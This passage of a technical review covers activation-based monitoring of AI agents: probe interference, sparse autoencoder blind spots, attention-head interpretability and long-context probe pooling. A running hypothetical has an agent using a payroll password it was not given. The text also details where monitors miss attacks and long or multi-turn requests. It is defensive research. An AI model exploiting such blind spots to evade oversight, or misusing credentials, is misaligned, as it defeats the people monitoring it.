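All these widths assume that the directions are random or specially designed, but a trained model's directions are neither. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, examined 40 published sets of directions from five model families. Of these, 24 were sparse autoencoder dictionaries and 16 were weight matrices from feed-forward networks.

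With the best possible linear readout, the interference that remained for random directions was within 0.05% of the theoretical minimum. For published directions, it was always between 0.6% and 20% above the minimum. Sparse autoencoders trained on a model with random weights also gave interference close to the minimum, so the extra interference seems to reflect what a model has learned rather than how the autoencoders were trained. This control used only one small model.

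They also calculated the number of active features at which at least one feature is certain to become unreadable, meaning that no linear rule with a threshold can be right for every combination. In the published sets this happened at 13 to 45 active features, 4 to 40 fewer than for random directions of the same shape. This result covers only the worst combination for the worst feature, and even random directions fail this test at the number of features that these autoencoders normally keep active. It therefore doesn't show that ordinary probes fail on ordinary text.

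### Could the model use what a probe can't read?

The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder takes many inner products, then applies a ReLU or keeps only the largest few. Vompa points out that this is still linear decoding under Garg and colleagues' theorem, as a linear probe is. But the model can process the same vector over many layers. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out iterative sparse decoding, so in principle a model could store features too densely for a linear probe to read and recover them later.

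In the password example, the activation at layer 40 might contain the fact that the agent shouldn't have this credential, but with so much interference that a linear probe on that layer would miss it. Layers 41 to 45 could then remove the interference, and the agent could act on the fact.

The model's design limits how long a feature can stay unreadable to a linear probe, because every attention head and every neuron also begins with a linear map of the residual stream. If a linear probe can't read a feature at layer 40, a single neuron in the next layer can't read it cleanly either. The model needs several layers to decode the feature, and if it writes the result back into the stream, a probe on a later layer can read it. The feature would then be unreadable for only a few layers. It could stay unreadable for longer if the model combined many partly decoded features directly into an action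 and never wrote out the feature the monitor is meant to detect.

Nobody has established how much this happens in language models. Vompa calls the connection between the theory and language models speculative. A proof that a transformer can implement an algorithm is also weak evidence that training produces that algorithm.

### Combinations that were not in the training data

Interference also affects how a probe generalises. Barin-Pacela and colleagues studied this with artificial data whose true features they knew. In a simple version with three features, two are active at a time. The training data pairs the first with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. A probe for the first feature can then do well on those pairs by partly relying on the second feature, but this shortcut fails when the first and third are active together.

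Sparse optimisation with the true feature directions was about 97% accurate on new combinations, even with 10,000 features. With directions learned from the data, it was 92% accurate for up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With many more features, it was less accurate than the probe. Sparse autoencoders were no more accurate than linear probes at any size.

The autoencoders' weak point was the dictionary, because many of its learned directions were substantially wrong. Replacing the one-step encoder with an iterative one, while keeping the same dictionary, didn't meaningfully improve recovery. With 5,000 features, the classical method of learning a dictionary also failed, and its directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

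A credential probe trained mostly on configuration files may learn to rely partly on features of those files. It may then miss a password that an agent finds in a chat message, because that combination of credential and context is new. Real probes don't always fail in such situations, as the prompt-injection results of Dong and colleagues show.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested their method on real activations in eight text-classification tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 95.8% with iterative decoding and a learned dictionary, 95.6% with a linear probe and 94.6% with a sparse autoencoder. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, it was 92.4% with iterative decoding and 92.2% with the other two. The gain over linear probes is too small to matter for most monitors. But these tests didn't hold out any combinations of features, so they don't measure the failure seen with the artificial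 data.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs an activation perfectly, and the part it misses might contain information a monitor needs. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024) studied this missing part in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They used texts of 1,024 tokens and left out the first 200 positions, which are easier to reconstruct.

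Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activation to the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The map predicted about half of the error vector, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% between autoencoders. The predictable part probably includes ordinary features that the autoencoder hasn't learned yet, and it shrank as the autoencoders got larger. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant at a given level of sparsity, even when the autoencoder was many times larger. When they trained new autoencoders on this part alone, they got worse reconstructions and features that were harder to interpret.

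When Engels and colleagues replaced the model's real activations with the reconstructions, its predictions got worse, and both parts of the error contributed in proportion to their size. A monitor that reads only dictionary features therefore misses some information that the model uses, although the experiment doesn't identify what that information is about.

A linear probe on the full activation can detect information that the autoencoder leaves out, if that information lies in a direction the probe can use. This may help explain why linear probes and the autoencoder gave different results in Aghzal and colleagues' web agent.

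Reported error figures for autoencoders can be misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that a few extremely large activations can dominate the usual score. For one autoencoder on a model's layer 18, the unexplained share of the variance was 15% with all activations included and 28% without the largest 0.8%. Good scores can also be uninformative. Shi and colleagues describe work in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values did almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests.

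### Decoders that work in several steps

Iterative decoders are the obvious remedy, and two recent autoencoder designs include one. MP-SAE, which Costa and colleagues proposed in 2025, finds the dictionary direction that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution and repeats the search on what is left. Vompa's IHT-SAE starts from an ordinary one-step estimate of the feature strengths. It then compares the reconstruction with the activation, corrects all the strengths together and keeps only the largest. It can repeat these steps as often as needed.

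Vompa tested both on layer 18 of Qwen3-4B with short children's stories, allowing 32 active features and a dictionary four times as wide as the activation. The test replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions and measured how much its prediction loss rose above the original 1.983. In the same test on CLIP, an image model, the original loss was 1.696.

| Autoencoder | Rise in loss, Qwen3-4B | Rise in loss, CLIP | Variance explained, CLIP |
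|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one step | 0.100 | 0.056 | 70.0% |
| IHT-SAE, 4 steps | 0.098 | 0.029 | 75.1% |
| IHT-SAE, 16 steps | 0.132 | 0.026 | 75.8% |
| MP-SAE, 32 steps | 0.041 | 0.020 | 76.2% |

In the language model, MP-SAE removed more than half of the damage, while IHT-SAE made no real difference with 4 steps and did harm with 16. Vompa's explanation is that a language model's activations contain a few very strong features and many weak ones, so subtracting the strong ones first keeps them from distorting the estimates of the rest. Both designs helped in the image model, where feature strengths are more even.

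For Qwen3-4B, every design explained between 99.88% and 99.90% of the variance, although the rise in loss differed by a factor of three across designs. A few huge activations seem to dominate the explained-variance score here too.

Engels and colleagues also replaced the one-step encoder with an iterative search, but this reduced the unpredictable part of the error only very slightly. They may have seen less benefit than MP-SAE because they kept the existing dictionaries, while MP-SAE learns its dictionary together with the iterative decoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments on artificial data suggest that this difference matters, since a better search can't compensate for wrong directions in the dictionary. Using the outputs of autoencoders trained on earlier parts of the model helped more in Engels and colleagues' tests.

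By Vompa's count, the 32 steps of MP-SAE take about 16 times as much computation as an ordinary autoencoder. That may be acceptable for investigating a suspicious episode, but running MP-SAE on every token would lose some of the computational savings of activation monitors. None of these tests measured whether an iterative decoder detects misbehaviour that a linear probe misses.

### Do longer contexts activate more features?

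All the bounds grow with $k$, the number of features active at once. If activations late in a transcript have more active features than early ones, interference gets worse as the agent works, even when attention has retrieved the right event.

Two measurements on short texts suggest this. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations in two language models. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent ways in which a set of activations varies. They made a separate estimate for each position in the text, using activations from many different texts, and the estimates rose steadily with position. In artificial data with the same kind of variation at every position, the estimates stayed almost constant.

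*Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, provides the other measurement. In the residual stream midway through Gemma 2 9B, the autoencoders' reconstruction error rose quickly over the first few tokens, then more slowly, and eventually levelled off.

Neither result directly measures the number of active features. Intrinsic dimension describes how much activations differ between texts, and texts have more ways to differ after 500 words than after five, even if each activation contains the same number of features. Reconstruction error may rise because later activations contain more features or rarer ones. The levelling off in *Gemma Scope* also suggests that any growth in the number of active features slows down. One reason to expect this is that the same interference affects the model's own layers, so training should discourage the model from keeping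 too many features active.

No one appears to have published a count of the active features in activations at 100,000 tokens or more, so we don't know whether $k$ keeps growing over the length of an agent's task.

Sparse autoencoders would have particular trouble if activations varied in more ways as the context grew. Many of them use a fixed number of features at every position, and Lubana and colleagues show that the standard training objective treats positions as independent, with the same expected sparsity throughout. They prove that when activations vary in at least as many ways as the number of features the autoencoder can use at once, even very similar activations can switch on different sets of features. A monitor that watches one feature might then lose it from one token to the next, although the underlying information had hardly changed.

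Their alternative first predicts as much of each activation as possible from the activations before it, then applies a sparse dictionary only to the remainder. In their data, the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of an activation's variance. Their method finds slowly changing context, such as the events of a story, in the predictable part. The fact that an agent saw a credential long ago would presumably be there too.

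The possible effect on a probe can be estimated by assuming that features point in random directions. In a vector of 8,192 numbers, 50 active features of strength 1 typically produce interference of about 0.08, and 200 produce about 0.16. An event with strength 1 would stand out clearly in both cases. But if attention dilution had reduced its strength to 0.3, it would be 3.8 times the typical interference with 50 active features and only 1.9 times with 200.

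## Can single attention heads be read as interpretable parts?

Most attention heads seem to do several jobs, and some jobs probably involve several heads. This makes it hard to catch the payroll login by finding the head that fetched the password and watching it. That plan would work if heads and jobs matched one to one, since Llama-3-70B has only 5,120 heads and each head's attention weights show exactly which positions it read.

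### Heads with several jobs

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. For each layer, they concatenated the heads' outputs $r_t$, before $W_O$ mixes them, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the result. Each feature's dictionary direction splits into one slice per head, and the norm of a slice shows how much that head contributes to the feature. After inspecting the ten features most closely tied to each head, they estimated that at least 90% of heads have several unrelated roles.

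In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe an early attention head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that has several different behaviours. It links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, links the pieces of long words, and attends from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model keep track of line width. Earlier work had noticed only the line-break behaviour. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The individual examples had not suggested a cutoff.

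A second head seemed to select answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples in ordinary text was a multiple-choice question. It appears to find earlier content that the model is about to repeat. An auditor who labelled a "credential head" from a few test prompts could make the same mistake and get alarms whenever the agent repeated anything.

An attention head that does several jobs can still be readable. Luger and colleagues point out that a head's output has many dimensions, so the head can write each job's result in a different direction, and a probe can tell the results apart. A single neuron can't do this because it writes along only one direction.

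### One job spread over several heads

Attention superposition is the hypothesis that a layer performs more distinct operations than it has heads by spreading one operation over several heads and using each head for several operations.

Suppose one head attends to passwords and user names, and another attends to passwords and dates. Each adds 1 along the same direction of the residual stream when it finds a match. A password then adds 2, while a user name or a date alone adds 1. A later neuron with a threshold of 1.5 responds to passwords, although neither head looks like a password detector. If the context contains a user name and a date but no password, the total is also 2 and the neuron activates by mistake. Overlapping features cause the same kind of interference.

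In *Further investigation of attention superposition*, Jermyn, Olah and Conerly deliberately built a case like this. They generated data from five artificial heads and trained a model with fewer heads to reproduce the five heads' behavior. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, describe the result as five units in superposition over two heads. The arrangement closely resembled how features were packed in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues.

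That shows superposition can happen, but the evidence from real language models is indirect. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a dictionary whose features move between positions through any weighted mix of a layer's heads. When they tied each feature to a single head, the dictionary usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features were harder to interpret. They consider this moderate evidence for superposition and describe all their results as preliminary. They also found that one dictionary for two layers needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries, so some operations may be spread across layers.

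### Replacing 32 heads with 32,000

He and colleagues tried to pull the operations apart. Their method, low-rank sparse attention, replaces a layer's heads with thousands of much simpler units. Unit $h$ reads one number from each earlier position, averages these numbers with its own attention weights, and writes the result along one direction $w_O^h$:

$$z_t^h = \sum_{j\le t} \alpha_{tj}^h\,\big(w_V^h\cdot x_j\big), \qquad \text{output}_t = \sum_{h\,\in\,\text{top } K} z_t^h\, w_O^h.$$

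Only the $K$ units with the largest $z$ contribute at each position. Training adjusts the units until their combined output matches that of the original layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 units replace the 32 heads of each layer, and 128 of them are active per token. The replacement has eight times as many parameters as the original layer.

The units copy simple content, but their queries and keys are as long as the original heads', and groups of units share them. When He and colleagues shortened the queries and keys in a small model, Pythia-160M, the error rose sharply. Choosing where to attend seems to need many dimensions even when the copied content needs only one.

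He and colleagues tested whether people could understand the units by having GPT-4o describe each one from its strongest examples, then predict from the description alone how the unit would behave on other text. They compared the scores with those of sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-160M. The units did better in 6 of 24 comparisons and worse in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15.

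The units also recovered behaviour already known from single heads, along with some finer detail. For the prompt "36+62=", three units in Llama-3.1-8B fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to last digits from 4 to 6, and one to last digits from 6 to 8, and only 36 satisfies all three. Other units attend back to words on one topic, such as the presidency, from every later token in a sentence. A similar unit for credentials would be useful to a monitor if it kept working over 124,000 tokens.

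He and colleagues then measured how much each original head contributes to each unit. They report in the main text that about 25% of units are spread over several heads, but their detailed count for Pythia-160M is higher. In that model, about half the units get at least 90% of their output from one head, a quarter need two heads to reach 90%, an eighth need three and an eighth need more.

These shares describe the replacement, which may divide the work differently from the model. In one test, the replacement left about 11% of the variance unexplained. Forcing the units to use the original heads' queries and keys raised the unexplained share only to 12.4%, so the heads' own attention patterns account for most of what the units do. Luger and colleagues note that a head that copies whole words ends up split among many units, since a unit that copies one direction can't represent it. As of May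 2026, they knew of no confirmed case of attention superposition in a real language model.

Whether single heads are interpretable matters less when detection uses a linear probe on the residual stream, because the probe reads the sum of the heads' outputs, whether one head produced the signal or five. Superposition is a problem for monitors that track individual heads, such as retrieval heads.

### Dictionary features that never switch on

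Researchers can also ignore the heads and train a sparse autoencoder on the layer's total attention output. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) connect a peculiar weakness of these autoencoders with the shape of the data. They collected 10 million activations of each kind from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how many directions the activations use.

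| Measure | Attention output | Feed-forward output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, share of full width | about 60% | about 90% | about 90% |
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 74.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Directions needed to recover 99% of the lost prediction quality | 39.1% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

The heads' outputs are concentrated in fewer than the 4,096 dimensions available, because different heads write into overlapping directions and $W_O$ weakens some directions much more than others. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in several model families and call it universal, though their figures contain exceptions. In Qwen3-4B, for example, the effective rank was higher for the attention output (1,122) than for the residual stream (990).

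A sparse autoencoder's features normally start as random directions spread over the whole space. Many point mostly along directions in which attention outputs hardly vary, so they rarely rank among the 50 strongest matches that the autoencoder keeps, and training never improves them. Wang and colleagues count a feature as dead if it doesn't activate once in 10 million tokens. By that measure, 87% of the features in a dictionary of one million were dead.

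The remedy is to compute the 768 directions along which the outputs vary most and project the dictionary's initial directions onto them. This projection constrains only the initial directions, and training can move them anywhere afterwards. With one million features, many were still dead, and getting the dead share below 1% also required an optimiser that skips inactive features instead of updating them with outdated momentum.

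Reviving the dead features recovered less information than their number would suggest. In a dictionary of 32,768 features, the new initialization cut the number of dead features from about 16,000 to 4, but reconstruction error fell by only 5%. Low rank is also not the only cause of dead features. With a smaller dictionary on the same layer, allowing 128 active features instead of 32 reduced the dead share from 69% to 15%, even though the activations were the same. Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation between low rank and dead features, but say the mechanism is unresolved.

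Dead features are mainly a failure of the dictionary, an analysis tool that the model never uses. Later layers read the heads' output directly, and that output is the same however good the dictionary is. If the dictionary has no feature for "this credential belongs to another task", a monitor that reads only dictionary features will miss that fact, though a linear probe on the same activation may detect it. Low effective rank doesn't mean that the model has lost the event either, since 60% of 4,096 directions is still about 2,500.

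The remedy could cause monitoring to miss rare events, because it favours directions in which activations vary a lot across ordinary text, and rare events add almost nothing to that variance. Wang and colleagues checked the neglected directions and found that hardly any features pointed into them, whether the autoencoder used the old initialisation or the new one. They suggest that either those directions contain no features of their own or the signals there are too weak for the autoencoder to learn. If the signals are too weak, a monitor that relies on the autoencoder could miss a single credential in a long transcript.

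### Why did the head attend there?

Suppose a monitor records that a head put 90% of its attention on one token at step 900. The record doesn't show what the head copied from that token, which $W_O W_V$ determines separately, or why the token's key matched the query.

The token a head attends to can be misleading, because an earlier head may have written information there from another token. In a text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambia features into the residual stream at "a". The later head, which often links things that don't belong together, matched those features with the one foreign country in the text. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia",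 the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. An agent could likewise pick up the password's origin from a comma at step 400, and a monitor that logs attended tokens would record the comma but not the origin.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention scores through the features at both ends. They start from a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction plus its error, $x_t = \sum_i f_{t,i}\,a_i + e_t$. The attention score is linear in each of the two activations, so it splits exactly into one term for each pair of features:

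$$\sqrt{d_h}\;s_{tj} = \sum_{i,k} f_{t,i}\,f_{j,k}\;\, a_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, a_k \;+\; \text{terms containing } e_t \text{ or } e_j.$$

Any bias counts as one more feature. In the password example, the largest term might pair "about to log in to payroll" at step 900 with "payroll credential" at step 12, which would help explain why the head attended to step 12. To study what information a head moves, Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to an earlier feature's influence on a later one. They multiply the head's attention weight by the strength with which $W_O W_V$ maps the earlier feature onto the later one.

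One of their cases shows why both are necessary. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Heads carry rather similar features from the word "banana" in both cases, so the copied content explains little of the difference. But different heads carry it, with one group attending when the colour fits the fruit and another when it doesn't. When Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow" with "red" only in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from yes to no.

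In another test, researchers weakened one feature in the keys of 3 to 10% of the heads, and the model could no longer repeat an aunt's name from the previous sentence. They needed to change so many heads partly because others seemed to take over when some stopped attending. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, weakening the feature in fewer than half as many heads was enough. A monitor that watches one head could therefore miss a retrieval that other heads perform.

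The method explains scores, but not the competition between positions that turns scores into weights. The 400 rival credentials in the earlier example reduced the password's weight without changing its score. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the rivals' scores too, but have no automatic way to identify which ones matter. The terms containing $e$ stay unexplained, and in one case they hid how the model had recognised the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. The decomposition also leaves out part of the effect of position on the scores.

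Tracing scores this way takes a lot of computation in long contexts. With 50 active features at each position, one score splits into 2,500 terms. At step 900, Llama-3-70B computes about 645 million scores for each new token, which would split into about 1.6 trillion terms. An investigator would have to choose a few heads and positions first, so tracing is better suited to examining a login that something else has flagged. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes a more targeted method, which finds the low-rank parts of the query-key space that encode particular properties, such as a word's semantic category, and measures how much each contributes to a score.

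### Training the model to attend to less

Another option is to change the model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) add a gate to every attention edge (a link between two positions in one head). Each gate is either open or closed, and a closed gate sets that edge's attention weight to exactly zero. Further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the model's prediction loss near a chosen limit.

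GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its edges and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44%. Draye and colleagues describe this as retaining the original loss, but they set the loss limits slightly above the original, at 3.50 instead of 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 instead of 2.25 for OLMo. This raises perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by about 2% and 4%. OLMo's scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed close to the original.

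Tracing became much easier. On a task of copying a string of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, while the original needed 61. Across four tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer edges. Calculating which heads connect which features took minutes instead of hours.

However, the explanation applies only to the sparse model. The most important heads in the sparse and original GPT-2 overlapped by 40 to 50%, but the most important edges overlapped by only 5 to 10%, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly matched heads. Tracing the sparse version is therefore weak evidence of how the original finds a password, so a developer who wanted to monitor an agent this way would have to deploy the sparse version.

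Draye and colleagues trained GPT-2 on sequences of 64 tokens and OLMo on 512. In a preliminary test of a small Llama model with a context of 8,192 tokens, the sparse version kept about 0.4% of its edges and found hidden facts as often as the dense one, about 92% of the time. If it kept the same share of edges at 126,000 tokens, each head would still read about 500 positions for every new token.

### Dictionaries trained on short texts

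Published dictionaries for attention were also trained on short texts. He et al. trained their units on 256 tokens at a time for Pythia-160M and 1,024 for Llama-3.1-8B. Wang et al. cut documents to 1,024 tokens for their autoencoders and to 2,048 for their version of He et al.'s units. The dictionaries that Draye et al. used to trace features in GPT-2 were trained on only 64 tokens at a time. The transcript before step 900 is about 60 times as long as the longest of these texts.

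None of these studies measured how a dictionary's error changes on inputs longer than its training texts. The levelling off that *Gemma Scope* reported is mildly encouraging, but it isn't evidence about inputs of 100,000 tokens. The error may well grow at that length. Gollapudi and colleagues found that attention dilution can fill a head's output with irrelevant content. A dictionary trained on short texts will have had few such mixtures in its training data, and if it keeps a fixed number of features, it may leave out the password's. Because He and colleagues' units compute their own softmax, their attention can also spread out at a different rate from the original heads'.

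The simple experiment still missing is to run a model on long agent transcripts, replace one layer's attention output with the dictionary's reconstruction, and plot the rise in prediction loss against position. An average over all tokens could hide the loss of one rare fact, so researchers should also plant a credential early in the transcript and check whether the model can still use it later with the reconstruction in place.

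## How well do activation probes work on very long inputs?

Like the dictionaries for attention outputs, probes take much less compute to train on short texts than on long ones. In their work on Gemini, Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of nearly a million tokens. Two standard designs missed most of the attacks, but a different rule for combining the scores fixed nearly all of the problem.

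### One request among 900,000 tokens

The probes had to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is difficult even in short prompts, because ordinary programmers and people who defend computer systems ask similar questions. The training set had about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them single short prompts.

Kramár and colleagues made long test prompts by surrounding requests with public code. The prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. The harmless prompts combined ordinary coding questions with code in the same way. After the researchers removed attacks that overlapped with the training data, 436 long attacks remained, so each percentage point in the results below represents only a few prompts.

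They also set each probe's alarm threshold using short prompts. They weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all real users are harmless.

### Four pooling rules

The simplest rule averages a linear score over all $n$ positions:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot x_j.$$

The other rules first pass each activation $x_j$ through a small neural network, which gives a shorter vector $y_j$. An attention probe with $H$ heads then computes

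$$f_{\text{attention}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\sum_{j} e^{q_h\cdot y_j}\,(v_h\cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j} e^{q_h\cdot y_j}}.$$

In each head, $v_h\cdot y_j$ measures how harmful position $j$ looks, and $q_h\cdot y_j$ determines how much that position counts in the average.

MultiMax drops the average and keeps only the highest score in each head:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\; v_h\cdot y_j.$$

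The rolling-window rule is a compromise. It computes an attention average inside every run of $w = 10$ consecutive tokens and keeps the highest of these averages. For one head, this is

$$f_{\text{rolling}} = \max_{t}\; \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} e^{q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} e^{q\cdot y_j}}.$$

Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 5, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the mean score is above 0. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the mean is 2. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.999, almost the same as for harmless code.

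An attention probe that gives each harmful token 20 times the weight of an ordinary one scores 4.7 on the short prompt and −0.99 on the long one. The ordinary tokens dilute the harmful ones, as they do in the model's own attention heads. For the harmful request to get half the weight in the long prompt, each of its tokens would need about 9,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, and training on short prompts doesn't push the probe toward a ratio that large. MultiMax and the rolling window score 5 at both lengths.

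When a probe uses the maximum score, one high score on a harmless token is enough to cause a false alarm, and a long prompt has many more tokens that could produce one. If the scores of harmless tokens were independent and normally distributed, a threshold 4 standard deviations above their mean would flag 3% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens and practically all of those with 900,000. Averaging over ten tokens makes a single unusual token less likely to trigger an alarm.

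### Missed attacks and false alarms

The table gives error rates in percent. The last two columns are for conversations of several messages, discussed below.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 8.2 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 3.3 |
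| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 4.9 |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 11.5 |
| Probe trained and read with MultiMax | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 | 3.3 |
| Attention probe read with MultiMax | 0.0 | 44.0 | 2.7 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 19.7 |

The first two probes could recognise attacks in short prompts, where they missed 13.7% and 10.0%. In long prompts they hardly ever raised an alarm at all. (The paper's text says that attention probes suffer from too many alarms on long inputs, but its results show the opposite.)

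Replacing the softmax with a hard maximum can turn a probe that misses long attacks into one that flags too many harmless prompts. An attention probe evaluated with a hard maximum caught every long attack but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, and a 20-head probe trained with MultiMax flagged 82% of them.

These results depend partly on the threshold. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks one fifth of the weight, the attention probe read with MultiMax flagged only 3.8% of harmless long prompts and missed 2.2% of long attacks, while the rolling-window probe flagged 0.4% and missed 10.0%. The ranking of the better designs is therefore uncertain, but the mean probe still missed every long attack and the ordinary attention probe missed 92%.

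A probe's performance also depends on chance in training. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. By resampling these runs, they estimated that the rolling-window probe would beat the ordinary attention probe more than 99% of the time. Another version had a slightly lower overall error, but its results varied much more between runs, so they chose the rolling-window probe for further experiments.

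They also searched for new probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and the best versions are kept. It started from an attention probe, tried about 2,500 designs and found ones that take maxima, as MultiMax does. The final design missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of harmless long prompts, which made it about as good overall as the rolling-window probe. However, AlphaEvolve's feedback included some results on long prompts, so this is weaker evidence that a design can generalise from short prompts alone.

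### Why training on long prompts costs 22 times as much

Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well as changing the pooling rule, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. The difficulty is in moving the activations, since the probe itself is small.

Kramár and colleagues could load the whole training set into the processors' memory once and reuse it in every pass when prompts were short, but the activations for long prompts don't fit. If Gemini's vectors were the size of Llama-3-70B's, one layer's activations would take up 16 gigabytes for a single million-token prompt and 16 terabytes for a thousand. The training system therefore has to move data in and out of memory continually and work in smaller batches. They wrote their own data-loading software for this, which improved their use of the processors about fivefold.

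Training probes on long inputs takes even more compute when developers compare many designs. AlphaEvolve's search through 2,500 probes would have needed far more compute if each one had required long training data. A pooling rule that works at any length removes that requirement, though developers still need long prompts to test it.

### Most of the failure was in the monitor

All of these probes read activations from the same layer of the same model, but changing either the pooling rule or the training data cut the share of missed long attacks from 88% to 3% or less, with few false alarms. The activations must therefore have kept the evidence of most of these attacks, because no probe can recover evidence they have lost. Most of the failure came from the probe, not from Gemini's architecture.

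For a request at the start of the prompt, this follows even without the experiment, because later code can't change the activations of the request's tokens. If a probe flags the request in a short prompt but misses it in a long one, the failure must be in the pooling step. A request at the end is a harder test, because the model computes the request's activations after reading all the code, and attention to that code could in principle disturb them. The low error rates suggest that this rarely made a request undetectable.

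Each harmful request in the study appears in one place, and a probe can detect it from the activations of the request's own tokens. In the password example, this is like reading step 12 directly, so the model doesn't have to carry information across 124,000 tokens. The study therefore doesn't test whether the model can retain information over long distances.

The long-prompt results also cover only one kind of misuse, and only in user input. Kramár and colleagues did not test probes on the model's output or examine whether a probe could raise an alarm partway through it.

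### Attacks that build up over several messages

The study's multi-turn attacks are its closest test of spread-out evidence. In these attacks, a user starts with innocent or ambiguous questions and becomes openly malicious over several messages. The rolling-window probe missed 26.3% of them, compared with 8.6% of short single-prompt attacks. The attention probe trained on long prompts still missed 29.3% of them.

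The attention probe read with MultiMax missed only 2.7%, but it flagged 70.5% of harmless conversations about security, apparently because it responded more to the subject than to the intent.

A window of ten tokens can catch a gradual attack only if the activations inside it already reflect what the user said earlier. The probe detected most of these attacks. It may have missed the rest because the activations lacked that information, or because the probe hadn't learned to use it. The second explanation is quite plausible, because the training set contained only 41 multi-turn attacks. Training on more of them would be an inexpensive way to test it, since the conversations don't need to be long.

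### Passing doubtful cases to a language model

A probe doesn't have to make every decision alone. In a cascade, the probe reads everything and a language model reads only the cases where the probe is unsure. With two thresholds $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, the rule is

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{no alarm} & \text{if } f \le \tau_1,\\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < f < \tau_2,\\ \text{alarm} & \text{if } f \ge \tau_2.\end{cases}$$

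Kramár and colleagues estimate that running their probes costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read every prompt. A cascade, in which the probe passes some prompts on to Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a lower error than Flash alone even at about one fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when the probe passed on about 8% of prompts. The uncertainty ranges are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is much better established than the accuracy gain.

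Combining the two monitors can improve detection because they make different mistakes. But an attack that the probe scores as clearly harmless never reaches the language model. If averaging gives a long attack the same score as ordinary code, the developer has to either let both through or send nearly all long prompts to the language model, which defeats the purpose of filtering with the probe first. Monitors that read text also miss more in longer transcripts, so the second stage doesn't fully solve the problem of long inputs.

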